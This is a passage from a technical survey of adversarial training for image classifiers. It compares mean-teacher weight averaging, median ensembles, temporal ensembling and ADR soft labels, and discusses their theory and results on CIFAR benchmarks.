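PGD-AT+MT returns the teacher, and the evidence supports that choice, though the teacher's advantage over the student shrinks during training. Soon after the first learning-rate cut, Zhang and colleagues found that the teacher was clearly more robust under PGD-10 than the student, which does not use EMA. The student's robust accuracy then rose gradually to a similar level. The gap between training and test robustness was almost the same for both networks and far smaller than for PGD-AT. Zhang and colleagues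 conclude that the consistency loss is mainly responsible for reducing robust overfitting, and that averaging adds a little robust accuracy.

How far this conclusion applies depends on what they mean by a student without EMA. If they mean a network trained with its own predictions as targets, the comparison shows that an unaveraged teacher prevents overfitting just as well. But they may mean the student from the same run, which learned from the averaged teacher throughout. Its small gap would not show whether the teacher needed averaging.

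Either way, deploying the teacher requires no extra computation and is the safer choice, especially when training stops early. The developer should then select the checkpoint by the teacher's robust accuracy on held-out images, because the teacher and student may perform best at different epochs.

PGD-AT+MT's training attacks target only the student, creating a mismatch with the averaged teacher that Hwang and colleagues call decoupling. They argue that attacks made against one member of an ensemble are too weak to train the whole ensemble. Their method takes an equal average of the weights from the last four epochs (1,564 sets of weights on CIFAR-10) and replaces the training weights with this average at the end of every epoch. The next attacks therefore initially target the averaged network. PGD-AT+MT never replaces the student's weights with the average, so the mismatch depends on how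 far the student moves during the period the teacher averages over.

Averaging can also cause problems when several networks are trained together. *Generalist++* (2025) trains separate base learners, with ordinary and adversarial training, alongside a global learner. Averaging the weights of all the base learners improved every measure, but averaging the weights of only one gave poor results on some measures, which the paper attributes to mismatched learning speeds.

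### Robust overfitting in the averaged weights

Averaging alone does not stop robust overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs and cut the learning rate two-thirds of the way through. The averaged weights were more robust than the latest ones, but their robust accuracy also declined after the cut. They attribute the decline to how quickly an exponential moving average discounts older weights. With their settings, weights from before the cut make up less than 0.001% of the final average, so almost all of it comes from the period of overfitting.

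A higher η delays the decline but also keeps more of the older student weights in the teacher. In a 200-epoch run with 391 steps per epoch, η would have to be 0.99994 for weights from before epoch 100 to make up even a tenth of the final teacher. The half-life would then be 30 epochs, so half of the teacher at epoch 100 would come from before epoch 70, when the student was worse.

This failure shows up in the averaged network's own robust accuracy on held-out images, measured every epoch under a multi-step attack. Rebuffi and colleagues used PGD with 40 steps. The student's robust accuracy can't be used instead, because the averaged network lags behind the student.

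Rebuffi and colleagues addressed this by stopping the student from overfitting. MixUp, and CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another, both kept the student's robust accuracy from falling, and the averaged network then improved until the end of training. MixUp's best checkpoint was worse than that of ordinary cropping without averaging, but better with it. Cutout did not prevent overfitting, and averaging helped it less. Rebuffi and colleagues infer that averaging helps most when successive versions of the network stay equally robust. If so, a consistency loss that slows overfitting should also make averaging more useful, and combining the two could produce a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains.

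Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *MEAT*, argue instead that overfitting makes some weights far too large and others far too small, and that averaging dilutes these outliers without removing them. Their method, median-ensemble adversarial training, saves the weights repeatedly during the second half of training and sets each weight of the final network to the median of its saved values. One more pass over the data then recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics. The table gives their robust accuracies under AutoAttack for a WRN-34-10. SEAT is an earlier defence built on an exponential moving average.

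| Method | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, last | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 45.6% | 42.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| PGD-AT, averaged weights | 52.8% | 49.9% | 28.8% | 25.2% |
| SEAT | 54.8% | 48.0% | 29.7% | 22.1% |
| MEAT | 55.2% | 54.3% | 30.6% | 27.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the median reduces the late decline from 2.9 points with averaged weights to 0.9. On CIFAR-100, it reduces the decline only from 3.6 points to 3.2. The PGD-AT baseline looks weak. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*, measured 51.7% on CIFAR-10 for an early-stopped PGD-AT network of the same architecture, so the declines within each row are more informative than the lead over PGD-AT.

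The case for outlying weights is not settled either. Hu and colleagues show that the weights in one layer are less spread out under MEAT, but the median also counts a checkpoint from the middle of training as much as one from the end. That alone could explain its advantage over an exponential average. Comparing the median with an equally weighted average of the same checkpoints would separate the two explanations. It is unclear whether Hu and colleagues did this, because they define their averaging baseline with the exponential formula but later say it gives every past model equal weight. They use the second description to explain why SEAT, which favours recent weights, declines more.

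MEAT is a way to build the network for deployment. It would be awkward as a teacher because the teacher has to change after every step, and computing a median requires many stored copies of the weights.

### Averaged weights in one-step training

Replacing the ten-step attack with a one-step attack shortens training. Jia and colleagues measured a drop from 4.4 hours to 0.9 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. But the one-step attack risks catastrophic overfitting, and averaging did not remove that risk. With a randomly started one-step attack and η = 0.999, the averaged network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.2% at its best checkpoint and 0% at its last. Clean accuracy rose from 78.8% to 84.9% between the same checkpoints, so monitoring it would not have revealed the collapse. Once the student has collapsed, every further update moves the average towards the collapsed weights.

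Jia and colleagues respond by making the decay rate depend on how well the training attack works. At each update they compute Λ, the student's accuracy on the attacked training images divided by its accuracy on the clean ones. A high Λ means that the attack rarely succeeds, which in one-step training is a sign of collapse. With ν as a threshold, the decay rate becomes

$$\tilde\eta = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \Lambda < \nu,\\ \eta\,\Lambda/\nu & \text{if } \Lambda \ge \nu, \end{cases}$$

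so that a suspect student contributes less. With this rule the averaged network finished at 46.6%, level with its best checkpoint.

The formula needs a cap on the decay rate. With η = 0.999, ν = 0.8 and Λ = 0.9, the rate is 1.12, and the update would subtract 12% of the student's weights from the teacher. Limiting the rate to 1 solves this, but at η = 0.999 it reaches 1 as soon as Λ exceeds ν by 0.1%. In practice, the capped rule is a switch that freezes the average while the attack is failing. Jia and colleagues give no value for ν, so the developer must choose one from a run that doesn't collapse. The rule protects only the average. The student stays collapsed unless something else helps it recover, and their full method adds better starting points for the attack and a smoothness penalty.

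The success rate of the training attack is the curve to watch. In Jia and colleagues' runs, it dropped abruptly at the same time as robust accuracy under PGD-10, around epoch 20 with the plain one-step attack and around epoch 70 when that attack used a random start. Their runs with a two-step attack never collapsed.

More recent work suggests that the average is often harder to ruin than this result implies. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the student and its average, with η = 0.9995, every 100 batches during one-step training. The student's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% within one 100-batch interval, while the average's accuracy stayed at 44–46% throughout the collapse. In published training curves for 11 other CIFAR-10 runs in which the student collapsed, the average also collapsed in four, 6 to 24 epochs after the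 student, and survived to the end of training in the other seven.

Pan's explanation is that the student drifts in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Moving the weights from the average to the collapsed student changed the loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69–77% of the robust accuracy, so training does almost nothing to reverse the drift. Averaging cancels much of the drift if it is random. But if the drift continues in one direction, as Pan argues it does in plain one-step training, it eventually moves the average too, which would fit the collapse that Jia and colleagues saw.

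This led Pan to use the average as a backup. Whenever the student's PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls too far below its previous best, training copies the averaged weights back into the student. The base method, which also penalises differences between the clean and attacked outputs, collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the resets and in none with them. The resets failed for plain one-step training without such penalties. Pan did not test the consistency loss of an averaged teacher, which is a related penalty.

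All of Pan's measurements used recomputed batch-normalisation statistics, and without them the average's advantage disappeared. An average that seems to have collapsed during a one-step run is therefore worth retesting with fresh statistics. The attack used for monitoring must also be strong enough. During the collapse, the student's accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, and only the ten-step attack revealed the failure.

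## Choosing the target the student learns from

A developer can train the student on the averaged teacher's class probabilities for each clean image in more than one way. PGD-AT+MT keeps the hard label and adds a separate penalty when the student disagrees with the teacher. ADR mixes the teacher's prediction into the label instead of adding a penalty. Temporal ensembling also adds a penalty, but it averages the network's past predictions instead of its weights. The choice matters most for images that the teacher gets wrong.

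### Squared error or KL divergence

Write t for the teacher's probabilities on the clean image and s for the student's on the attacked one. The penalty can be a squared error or a KL divergence, and the KL divergence has two directions because it isn't symmetric:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sum_k (s_k - t_k)^2, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,s) = \sum_k t_k \ln\frac{t_k}{s_k}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,t) = \sum_k s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{t_k}.$$

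KL(t‖s), KL(s‖t) and the squared error are each zero only when the teacher's and student's predictions match. KL(t‖s) grows without limit as the student's probability for a class the teacher favours approaches zero, and KL(s‖t) does the same with the roles reversed. The squared error never exceeds 2.

TRADES puts the clean prediction first, which corresponds to KL(t‖s), but Zhang and colleagues write their KL penalty as KL(s‖t). PyTorch's KL function computes KL(t‖s) when given the student's log-probabilities and then the teacher's probabilities. To compute KL(s‖t), a developer has to pass the teacher's log-probabilities and then the student's probabilities.

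The table compares the losses for two students, one mildly wrong and one confidently wrong, when the teacher predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and class 1 is the true class. The gradient is with respect to the student's logit for the true class, and a more negative value means a stronger push towards that class.

| Loss | Value, student (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | Gradient | Value, student (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | Gradient |
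|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, summed | 0.180 | −0.264 | 1.093 | −0.029 |
| KL(t‖s) | 0.208 | −0.300 | 2.886 | −0.690 |
| KL(s‖t) | 0.234 | −0.318 | 1.492 | −0.057 |

The losses are almost interchangeable for the mildly wrong student, but for the confidently wrong one, the gradient of KL(t‖s) is 24 times that of the squared error. The squared error's gradient contains the student's own probability for the class as a factor, here 0.01, so it shrinks when the student is furthest from the teacher. KL(s‖t) has the same weakness. At λ = 30, the squared-error term pushes the true class up slightly less than the hard label does (−0.87 against −0.99), whereas for the mildly wrong student it pushes about 13 times as hard as the label. Such confident mistakes are less common in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Wu and colleagues found that a robust ResNet-18 tends to be unsure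 of the images it misclassifies.

KL divergence is also more sensitive than squared error to errors in small probabilities. When the student's and teacher's predictions are close, KL(t‖s) is roughly half the sum of (s_k − t_k)²/t_k, so an error of 0.01 on a class with probability 0.01 adds fifty times as much to the loss as the same error on a class with probability 0.5. Squared error weights both equally, so small probabilities have little effect on it, even though they carry much of the teacher's extra information in the usual account of distillation.

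With KL(t‖s) and a fixed teacher, the separate penalty is equivalent to the soft label ỹ used in distillation, and the consistency weight sets the mixing ratio:

$$L(s, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,s) = (1+\lambda)\, L(s, \tilde y) + \text{const}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A weight of λ = 30 corresponds to a mixing ratio of 0.968, and λ = 19 to a ratio of 0.95. The factor 1 + λ doesn't affect the attack, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. But it multiplies the student's gradient, so switching from the penalty to the soft label without retuning the learning rate changes the size of the student's steps. Neither the squared error nor KL(s‖t) can be rewritten as a soft label in this way.

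### Why Zhang and colleagues chose squared error

Zhang and colleagues first compared the two penalties with the network as its own teacher, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Both penalties reduced the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Squared error reduced it more and gave higher robust accuracy on test images, but it gave the lowest clean accuracy. They then compared the penalties with the averaged teacher, starting both runs from the same checkpoint at epoch 99. Squared error still gave slightly higher robust accuracy under PGD-10 and a smaller gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that squared error is better at limiting overconfident predictions.

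That comparison kept all other settings the same, but this doesn't make the penalties equally strong. When the student is mildly wrong, squared error summed over the classes gives a gradient about as large as that of KL(t‖s), while averaging over ten classes makes it only a tenth as large. A run with one shared λ can't show whether squared error did better because of its shape or because its strength happened to suit that λ. Tuning λ separately for each penalty would settle this.

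Work outside adversarial training gives squared error some support. Laine and Aila found it slightly but consistently better than cross-entropy as the penalty in their semi-supervised experiments. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021) also reports that squared error beats KL in ordinary distillation, but its squared error compares logits instead of probabilities. The gradient is then proportional to the difference between the logits, so it doesn't fade when the student is confident. The result is therefore no evidence for the squared error that PGD-AT+MT uses.

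### How heavily to weight the penalty

Zhang and colleagues chose the consistency weight λ by training on CIFAR-10 with values of 10, 20 and 30. As λ increased, robust accuracy on test images under PGD-10 rose and the gap between training and test shrank, so they adopted 30. This was the highest value they tried, and a higher one might do better.

The runs used a decay rate of η = 0.99 rather than the recommended 0.999, and the comparison doesn't include clean accuracy or AutoAttack results. The most likely drawback of a higher λ is lower clean accuracy, since the self-taught version with squared error had already reduced it.

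Raising λ from 10 to 30 changes the student's target very little. If the teacher's prediction is fixed at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the summed loss is smallest when the student gives the true class a probability of 0.745 at λ = 10, 0.723 at λ = 20 and 0.716 at λ = 30. A weight of 10 already puts the student's target close to the teacher's prediction, and higher weights mainly penalize deviations from that target more heavily. Zhang and colleagues used λ = 10 for the larger WideResNet-28-10, which they also trained with dropout, so 30 is not a safe default for every network.

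### Averaging predictions instead of weights

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, brought temporal ensembling from semi-supervised learning into adversarial training. Their method, PGD-AT+TE, stores a vector p_i for every training image and updates it once per epoch with the current network's prediction on the clean image:

$$p_i \leftarrow \eta\, p_i + (1-\eta)\, f(x_i;\theta).$$

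The student's loss is then

$$L\big(f(x_i';\theta),\, y_i\big) + \lambda\, \big\| f(x_i';\theta) - \hat p_i \big\|^2,$$

where p̂_i is p_i rescaled to sum to 1. As in PGD-AT+MT, the attack maximises the whole expression. The rescaling matters only at first. A vector that starts at zero sums to 1 − η^n after n updates, which is 0.1 after one epoch at η = 0.9 but practically 1 after a hundred.

Dong and colleagues use η = 0.9 and λ = 30 with a Gaussian ramp-up. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* does not specify the starting epoch, but *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) describes the same method with the penalty starting near the first learning-rate cut.

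This η applies once per epoch, so an old prediction has a half-life of 6.6 epochs, compared with 1.8 for the averaged teacher at η = 0.999. The learning rate drops at epoch 100, and almost seven epochs later, half of each stored target still comes from predictions made before the drop.

The usual objection to temporal ensembling is its memory use, since it stores a table with one number per class for every training image. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* warns that this takes a lot of memory for large data sets and for tasks that need a prediction at every pixel. For CIFAR-10, the table holds 500,000 numbers, or 2 MB at four bytes each, compared with about 45 MB for a second copy of a ResNet-18 with its 11 million weights. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images and a thousand classes, the table would take about 5 GB. It can stay off the graphics card because training reads each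 entry only once per epoch, and Laine and Aila suggest keeping it in a file on disk.

Temporal ensembling also loses its original speed advantage in adversarial training. Laine and Aila could reuse predictions already computed during training. PGD-AT computes predictions only on attacked images, so PGD-AT+TE needs an extra forward pass on each clean image, as an averaged teacher does.

A stored target comes from earlier epochs, when the image had a different random crop and perhaps a different flip. The averaged teacher classifies the same version of the image that the student's attack starts from. In Laine and Aila's experiments, giving both predictions the same flip improved results by about half a percentage point. The averaged teacher is the better default when the second copy of the weights fits in memory, both because it sees the same version of the image and because its targets are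 more recent.

Temporal ensembling, however, is useful for judging what targets contribute. It trains and returns a single, unaveraged network, so any lead over PGD-AT must come from the targets. Dong and colleagues report that it reaches 50.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best CIFAR-10 checkpoint, compared with 47.7% for PGD-AT.

### Mixing the teacher's prediction into the label

PGD-AT+MT and PGD-AT+TE keep the hard label in a separate term and add their penalties only once the network is fairly accurate. After that, a wrong target still gets full weight, because neither method checks its targets against the label. ADR does check them, so it can use the teacher from the first epoch.

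Wu and colleagues build the new label in three steps. They begin by dividing the teacher's logits z_t by a temperature τ, which gives the softened prediction

$$P = \mathrm{softmax}\big( z_t(x)/\tau \big).$$

At τ = 2, a teacher whose ordinary output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives (0.52, 0.28, 0.20).

Next comes the mixing ratio for this particular image. Let y be the true class and ψ the class to which the teacher gives the highest probability. With ρ for the ratio that the schedule sets at this point in training, the corrected ratio is

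$$\rho_i = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big( \rho - (P_\psi - P_y) \big).$$

If the teacher is right, ψ and y are the same class, so ρ_i equals ρ. If it is wrong, its share of the label falls by the gap between its scores for ψ and y. Clipping keeps ρ_i between 0 and 1.

The last step mixes the softened prediction with the hard label, written **y** as a vector:

$$\tilde y = \rho_i\, P + (1-\rho_i)\, \mathbf{y}.$$

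This soft label replaces the hard one in both the attack and the student's update, and the rest of PGD-AT is unchanged. With TRADES, it replaces the hard label in the cross-entropy term. The weight average has a decay rate of 0.995, which gives a half-life of about a third of an epoch. ADR produces both a student and its weight average, and Wu and colleagues report results for each, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the targets from that of the averaging.

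ADR applies the temperature τ only to the teacher. The standard distillation loss, which *LTD* (2021) sets out, divides both the teacher's and the student's logits by τ, so the loss is zero when their logits match. In ADR, if the teacher and student both give the true class a probability of 0.7, the student's target for that class at τ = 2 and ρ = 0.95 is only 0.55, so training pushes the student to become less confident.

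Because the teacher is an average of past students, its predictions also become flatter, and so do the next labels. How flat they could become depends on the final temperature. Suppose a ten-class student fits its labels exactly and the teacher's predictions come to match the student's. At τ = 2 and ρ = 0.95, the labels settle at a probability of 0.18 for the true class and 0.09 for each of the others. At τ = 1, they converge to the hard label for any ρ below 1. Real students don't fit their labels that well, so these results only indicate tendencies. But Wu and colleagues did find that, on CIFAR-10, a network's predictions were generally flatter with ADR than with PGD-AT.

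### When the teacher is wrong

Suppose the softened teacher gives the true class 0.3, a wrong class 0.5 and the remaining class 0.2, and the schedule has reached ρ = 0.9. The teacher's margin of error is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the corrected ratio is 0.7 and the label is

$$0.7 \times (0.3,\, 0.5,\, 0.2) + 0.3 \times (1,\, 0,\, 0) = (0.51,\, 0.35,\, 0.14).$$

Without the correction, the label would have been (0.37, 0.45, 0.18), and the student would have learned the wrong class.

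With the same teacher and a student that predicts (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), PGD-AT+MT at λ = 30 would again lower the correct logit, since the total gradient is +1.08. With ADR's label, the gradient is 0.4 − 0.51 = −0.11, which raises the correct logit.

The correction works for any teacher prediction as long as ρ is at most 1. Write Δ for the margin P_ψ − P_y, which is never negative. If Δ is at least ρ, the corrected ratio is zero and the student gets the plain hard label. Otherwise ρ_i = ρ − Δ, and the true class leads any other class k in the label by

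$$\tilde y_y - \tilde y_k = 1 - \rho_i\,(1 + P_k - P_y) \;\ge\; 1 - (\rho - \Delta)(1 + \Delta) = (1-\rho)(1+\Delta) + \Delta^2 .$$

The inequality holds because no class's probability exceeds ψ, so P_k − P_y is at most Δ. Both terms on the right are non-negative when ρ ≤ 1, so the true class's probability is never lower than another class's. In the example, the terms sum to 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.04 = 0.16, which is the lead of 0.51 over 0.35. When ρ ≤ 0.95, the lead is always at least 0.05.

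ADR's correction has the odd effect of making the label harder the more wrong the teacher is. Suppose ρ = 0.9 and the true class is listed first. A teacher that is split between two classes, at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), produces a label with 0.46 on the true class, while a teacher that is badly wrong, at (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), produces one with 0.68. If the teacher is badly wrong because the image looks like another class or is mislabelled, the student gets a confident target when a cautious one would be better. Dong and colleagues argue that hard labels do the most harm on such images. The correction assumes that the data set's label is right, which is reasonable for a carefully labelled data set but doubtful for a noisy one.

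### Schedules, ablation and tuning

Wu and colleagues change both ρ and τ during training, because the teacher improves as training goes on. Each setting follows a cosine curve, which changes slowly at the beginning and end and fastest in the middle. With u for the completed fraction of training, the usual form is

$$v(u) = v_{\text{end}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(v_{\text{start}} - v_{\text{end}})\,(1 + \cos \pi u).$$

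| Data set | Epochs | Mixing ratio ρ | Temperature τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 0.7 to 0.95 | 2.5 to 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0.7 to 0.95 | 1.5 to 1 |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 80 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 2 to 1.5 |

Halfway through a CIFAR-10 run, the ratio ρ is 0.825 and the temperature τ is 2.25. The falling temperature sharpens the teacher's prediction, while the rising ratio takes weight away from the hard label. If the teacher's ordinary output stays at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the true class's share of the label falls from 0.64 at the start to 0.55 at the end, so the ratio has the larger effect. In a real run, the teacher also grows more confident, which counteracts this fall.

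Wu and colleagues start with a high temperature so that an untrained teacher's output will be close to uniform. A temperature of 2.5 has little of this effect by itself, since it only flattens (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.48, 0.29, 0.22). The lower starting ratio and the per-image correction protect the student more from a poor early teacher. In any case, a poor early teacher does not seem to reduce robustness much. When Wu and colleagues started ADR on CIFAR-10 from a network already trained with PGD-AT, its best robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.1%, compared with 50.4% from random weights, although clean accuracy rose by 1.25 points.

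The ablation covers a grid of constant values for ρ and the temperature τ, plus runs that anneal them. Clean accuracy was best with a small ρ and τ = 3. Robust accuracy was best with a moderately large ρ and a suitable τ, and annealing both improved it further. No single pair of values was best for both measures, so a developer has to decide before tuning how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

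The grid includes label smoothing, which is ADR's limit as the temperature goes to infinity. It is an important control for any test of a teacher's targets, because those targets might help only by being soft. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, label smoothing alone raised PGD-AT's best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.7% to 49.0%, a little under half of the gain from temporal ensembling's stored predictions. At the end of training, the gain from label smoothing was only a third of that from the stored predictions.

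Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the best temperature and mixing ratio depend on the data set and that a poor choice limits the gain. They leave automatic selection to future work. The best settings may also depend on the network. To avoid another search, they reused the ResNet-18 values for the larger WRN-34-10, and they suggest that this may explain why clean accuracy fell slightly in some of those runs. For a new data set, a developer has to find four numbers, the start and end values of the temperature and mixing-ratio schedules, and each trial is a full adversarial training run. The PGD-AT baseline should get comparable tuning, because otherwise part of ADR's apparent gain may come from the extra tuning.

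## Why agreement with an averaged teacher might help

Zhang and colleagues borrowed the averaged teacher from semi-supervised learning because its consistency loss resembled the aim of adversarial training, and they left the theory to future work. The available explanations come from related results: the error bound behind TRADES, an account of label noise, the flatness of the loss around averaged weights, and the calibration of robust networks. They include proofs, measurements and conjectures, and several apply equally to other soft labels or to weight averaging alone.

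### The TRADES bound and the second network

TRADES comes with a proof for two classes. Let f(x) be a single score whose sign gives the predicted class, and let y be +1 or −1. The robust error is exactly the natural error plus the boundary error, but gradient descent cannot reduce either directly, because both merely count mistakes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues therefore bound them with a training loss φ:

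$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \phi\big(\beta f(x')\,f(x)\big).$$

Here R*_nat is the lowest natural error that any classifier can reach, R_φ is the average of φ(y f(x)), and R*_φ is the lowest possible value of R_φ. The increasing function ψ depends on φ and is the identity for the hinge loss. The proof requires that minimising φ favours the more probable class and that φ(0) ≥ 1.

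The last term is an upper bound on the boundary error. If x lies within ε of the decision boundary, the attacker can reach a point where the score is zero, and φ is at least 1 there. The maximum is therefore at least 1 for every such input and never negative for the others, so its average is at least the boundary error.

On a test with handwritten 1s and 3s, the right-hand side of the bound was about 1.2–1.3% and the left-hand side was 0.6–0.7%, so the bound was loose by about a factor of two on an easy task. Zhang, Xing and colleagues call their objective a heuristic for more than two classes, which includes CIFAR-10.

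The bound concerns how much one network's output changes under attack. An averaged teacher brings in a second network, and the triangle inequality connects the two cases. With f now standing for the vector of class probabilities,

$$\| f(x';\theta_s) - f(x;\theta_s) \| \;\le\; \| f(x';\theta_s) - f(x;\theta_t) \| + \| f(x;\theta_t) - f(x;\theta_s) \|.$$

PGD-AT+MT penalises the first term on the right, the distance between the student's output on the attacked image and the teacher's on the clean one, but not the second, the distance between the two networks' outputs on the clean image. Since the student never trains on clean images, its outputs on them could in principle drift away from the teacher's, even if its outputs on attacked images match the teacher's outputs on the clean versions.

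That drift is limited because the attacker may also choose the clean image. If M is the largest value of the combined training loss within the budget, then λ‖f(x′;θ_s) − f(x;θ_t)‖² is at most M at every allowed point, including x′ = x, because the cross-entropy is never negative. The student's predictions on x and x′ are therefore each within √(M/λ) of the teacher's prediction on x, so they differ from each other by at most 2√(M/λ). With the squared error summed over classes, λ = 30 and M = 1.2, this limit is 0.4, compared with a largest possible distance of about 1.41. But the limit holds only if M is the true maximum, which a ten-step attack may miss, and a small loss on training images guarantees nothing about test images.

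The student's robust accuracy is more directly connected to the teacher. Suppose the teacher classifies the clean image correctly, with the true class ahead of the runner-up by m. Any prediction at a Euclidean distance of less than m/√2 from the teacher's still ranks the true class first. If the teacher predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the lead is 0.5 and the student's prediction can be up to about 0.35 away. The argument fails when the teacher is wrong, and when the teacher's lead is small, it covers only predictions very close to the teacher's.

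Developers usually deploy the teacher, though, and its own change under attack involves a different gap:

$$\| f(x';\theta_t) - f(x;\theta_t) \| \;\le\; \| f(x';\theta_t) - f(x';\theta_s) \| + \| f(x';\theta_s) - f(x;\theta_t) \|.$$

The first term on the right is the disagreement between teacher and student on the same attacked image. It should be small when the two sets of weights are close, but nothing enforces this, because the attacks used in training target only the student.

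The inequalities hold for any second network, whether or not it is an average, so they explain why a consistency loss can help but not why averaging the teacher should help more.

### Hard labels on attacked images

Label noise is one reason to prefer the teacher's prediction to the hard label. Dong, Xu and colleagues conjecture that robust overfitting comes from memorising hard labels. A classifier should be less confident about attacked versions of images that lie close to a decision boundary, but hard labels train it to be certain.

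They first showed that networks can memorise labels under attack by training a WRN-28-10, a large image network, on CIFAR-10 with random labels. TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, so the network had enough capacity to fit labels unrelated to the images. PGD-AT failed to converge, apparently because its gradients changed abruptly with small changes in the weights. When only some of the labels were corrupted, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, until training stopped converging.

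Two further observations support their conjecture about ordinary labels. Robust overfitting did not occur with a small perturbation budget, where these labels should fit attacked images better. The difficult images were also largely the same across networks. When Dong, Xu and colleagues ranked the training images by adversarial loss in two networks trained from different random seeds, the rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85. Ignoring ties, this means that the networks agreed on which of two images was harder in about 92% of pairs. Difficulty therefore depends largely on the data. But neither observation isolates the effect of the labels, because a smaller budget makes the whole task easier and a difficult image need not have an unsuitable label.

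Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, tried to turn the idea into a theorem. They treat the true label of an image as a probability distribution, which an attack can shift while the training label stays the same. If an attack lowers the true class's probability from 1 to 0.9, then about 10% of the labels on such images are wrong in this sense. For an attacker who knows the true distribution and takes a single gradient step, they prove that the share of wrong labels satisfies

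$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{G} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_{\max} - s.$$

Here q is the average probability of the assigned labels on clean images, and G limits how steeply the true class's probability can change. σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of that probability's matrix of second derivatives. The sampling term s is about 0.006 for 50,000 images at 95% confidence.

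The theorem is of little use for clear images, because its only positive term shrinks to zero as q approaches 1. The proof also assumes that σ_min is positive, meaning that the true class's probability curves upwards in every direction. This assumption fails for an image at a peak of that probability, where a typical picture of a cat might be.

A second theorem replaces the ideal attacker with a trained network. It uses another triangle inequality to show that if the network's prediction changes under attack but stays close to the true distribution throughout, the true distribution must change too. The guarantee that the prediction stays close depends on how many balls of radius at least ε it takes to cover the training images. For CIFAR-10 at 95% confidence, the guarantee is informative only if fewer than about 2,700 balls cover all 50,000 images. Different photographs rarely lie that close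 together, and larger balls add another error term, so the guarantee is probably uninformative in practice.

Their experiments are more persuasive. Dong, Liu and Shang attacked each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a WRN-28-5 on this fixed set in the ordinary way. The network overfitted markedly when the attack budget was 16/255, but not when it was trained on the clean images or on images with Gaussian noise of radius as large as 80/255. Perturbing the images is therefore not enough to cause overfitting, and the attack does not have to keep changing during training. Unlike the noise, the attack systematically changes the features that separate the classes, which fits the label-noise account.

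In full adversarial training, they also found that overfitting weakened with a smaller budget or with training images that an ensemble of networks classified confidently. When they trained the WRN-28-5 for more than 1,000 epochs, its robust test error rose as usual and then fell again. Ordinary training shows the same double descent when many labels are wrong.

The account only partly fits an averaged teacher. Dong, Liu and Shang's remedy takes its soft labels from a separately trained robust network's predictions on attacked images, since those are the images whose labels need correcting. The averaged teacher classifies the clean image, so its prediction can reflect ambiguity already in that image but does not estimate the shift that the attack causes. The prediction may still be closer than the hard label to the right label for the attacked image, because an adversarially trained teacher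 tends to make less confident predictions on clean images too.

### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

The averaged teacher's particular advantage should lie in better targets. A Taylor expansion shows why its prediction resembles the average prediction of recent students. Write θ_k for the student's weights k steps ago and a_k = (1 − η)η^k for their share of the teacher. After many steps these shares sum to practically 1, so the differences d_k = θ_k − θ_t average to zero. For the probability of one class,

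$$f(x;\theta_k) = f(x;\theta_t) + \nabla f \cdot d_k + \tfrac12\, d_k^{\top} H d_k + \dots$$

where the gradient ∇f and the matrix of second derivatives H are taken with respect to the weights, at θ_t. In the weighted average the gradient terms cancel:

$$\sum_k a_k f(x;\theta_k) = f(x;\theta_t) + \tfrac12 \sum_k a_k\, d_k^{\top} H d_k + \dots$$

To first order, averaging the weights of past students gives the same result as averaging their predictions. The teacher therefore approximates an ensemble of those students in a single forward pass, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between their weights.

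A two-class example shows how this breaks down. Suppose two students give the true class logit leads of 1.5 and 2.5, and the network with averaged weights gives it a lead of 2. The students' average probability is 0.871, close to the averaged network's 0.881. If the students' leads are −2 and 6 instead, their average probability is 0.56, but the averaged network still gives 0.88. The second-order term predicts a difference of 0.64 here, twice the actual one, so the correction is no longer accurate either.

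The approximation is therefore least reliable when the average spans a large movement of the weights, such as the one that can follow a cut in the learning rate. It also assumes that the output has second derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks where a unit switches on or off. Wrong batch-normalisation statistics invalidate it too, because the network then computes a different function from the one in the expansion. Even if the approximation is close on typical images, it may be poor on an image that an attacker has chosen to exploit the curvature.

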